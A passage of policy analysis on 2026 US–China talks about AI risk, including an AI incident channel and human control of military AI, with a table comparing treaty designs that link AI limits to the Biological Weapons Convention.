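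Some AI companies now accept limited restraint. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development, and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness". OpenAI asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings. A ban on AI bioweapons would barely affect these companies, because they do not want to sell such weapons. A cap on training would restrict their main business, and they have more reason to accept one if it also binds their Chinese rivals.

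### The US–China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments came closest to the subject of biological weapons in May, when Trump visited Beijing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such actors would include a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing the Wall Street Journal, described an agenda of three risks. The weapons treaties barely cover one of these, unexpected failures or loss of control.

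American and Chinese experts had done preparatory work in unofficial talks on AI and national security. R. David Edelman had taken part in them for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview published in July, he discussed the two sides' shared concern about biological and cyber risks from AI.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item sets up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list does not mention biological weapons.

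As Trump and Xi met, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged them to start work on AI and biological weapons at once. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, he argues that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If the United States shuts China out of advanced AI, Chinese leaders may wonder what else it intends, including whether it wants biological weapons. On this argument, the two subjects affect each other even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon, because mistrust alone could start an arms race.

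By November, Bessent was describing an arrangement looser than a protocol. In a speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Either country could use the new channel to alert the other to a serious incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

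Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He first described this as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later, much more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Both versions go beyond the 2024 understanding between the two countries, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

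Bessent did not mention biological weapons in his reported remarks before or after Shenzhen. The leaders may have raised them in private, and they will have another chance if they meet in Miami in mid-December as planned.

The November talks are also a small test of linkage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The trade talks produced no announced agreement. The leaders still reached their military understanding, evidently because neither made it depend on chips or tariffs. The understanding also required little of either country, since neither had to give up a weapon or accept inspectors.

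### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who could block it | What failure would damage | AI risks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration at the 2027 BWC review conference | Any BWC member | Slightly, the view that the ban already covers AI | Everything except biological weapons work |
| BWC protocol with AI limits | Any BWC member, then 34 US senators | Progress on biological verification | Most risks unrelated to biology |
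| US–China pledge on weapons misuse | Either government | The new AI dialogue | Loss of control, most cyberattacks and developers elsewhere |
| Conditional package | Countries that supply chips, or any state that can do without the reward | Relations with developing countries in the BWC | Depends on the AI agreement |
| Parallel agreements that refer to each other | The United States or China on AI; any BWC member on biology | Mainly the agreement that fails | Few in principle, but small biological design tools could fall between the two |

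BWC members could probably agree most easily on a declaration. Past review conferences have affirmed that the convention covers new scientific developments, so in 2027 members would only be naming AI as one of them. The United States wants more attention to the articles that ban biological weapons, and China wants to prevent misuse of AI. The likely objections are familiar. Many delegates prefer not to name technologies, and Iran could ask for a matching sentence on sharing AI for peaceful purposes. If members rejected the text, a government accused of using AI for weapons could cite the rejection in its defence, so the sponsors would be wise to check that they have enough support before proposing it. OPCW members could adopt a similar understanding on chemical weapons more easily, because they would need only a two-thirds vote.

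A protocol would take far longer. Its negotiators would face every objection to both inspections and AI limits, under the same consensus rule that ended the talks in 2001. The negotiations might also damage the verification group that members have spent four years preparing. Even a successful protocol could leave out risks that worry many supporters of AI limits, such as loss of control, because a government that opposed a general cap could fairly argue that these have nothing to do with germs. A narrower protocol could require members to make their developers test models for dangerous biological knowledge. This would fit the BWC much better, but the United States is currently questioning even a mention of legally binding measures.

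The United States and China could make a pledge without asking anyone else. The Shenzhen understanding and the 1971 US–Soviet agreements on accidental war and the hotline are useful precedents. A promise not to make biological weapons with AI would add little in law, since both countries already belong to the BWC, and the Soviet programme shows that an unverified promise may be worth little. The two governments could do more by holding their companies to common minimum safeguards. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so users whom one company refused would have fewer permissive competitors to turn to. The obstacle is mistrust. Bessent talks of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and regards the American lead as the best defence against them.

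A conditional package needs a reward that reluctant states want and that members can withhold. Advanced chips look suitable because so few companies make them. The annotated treaty would deny outsiders any chips that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. The CWC's trade rules worked similarly on the Gulf states, but not on Egypt, which had little to lose. China may also come to have less to lose. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States allows it to buy, because it is trying to build its own. He also thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, access to chips would keep some of its value as a reward.

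The conditions the members set for access to chips would matter just as much. Requiring BWC membership would affect only a few countries. Requiring biological inspections would affect almost all of them, and the United States would be asking others to accept something it resists itself. Developing countries that already see export controls as a breach of Article X would probably raise that grievance again in the BWC.

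With parallel agreements, a failure in one negotiation would do the least damage to the other. Iran could not block a limit on AI training by objecting to a paragraph on sanctions, and a dispute over data centres would not stop BWC members from creating their scientific mechanism. The AI agreement could also cover loss of control of AI and other dangers that don't belong in a weapons treaty. It would still need the consent of the United States and China, and neither government is offering to accept a cap on training.

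The history of the BWC suggests that governments choosing parallel agreements should check that the two texts leave no gap like the one between the BWC and the Geneva Protocol, particularly for biological design tools that need little computing power. It also suggests that a promise in one agreement to negotiate the other needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it, both of which Article IX of the BWC lacked.
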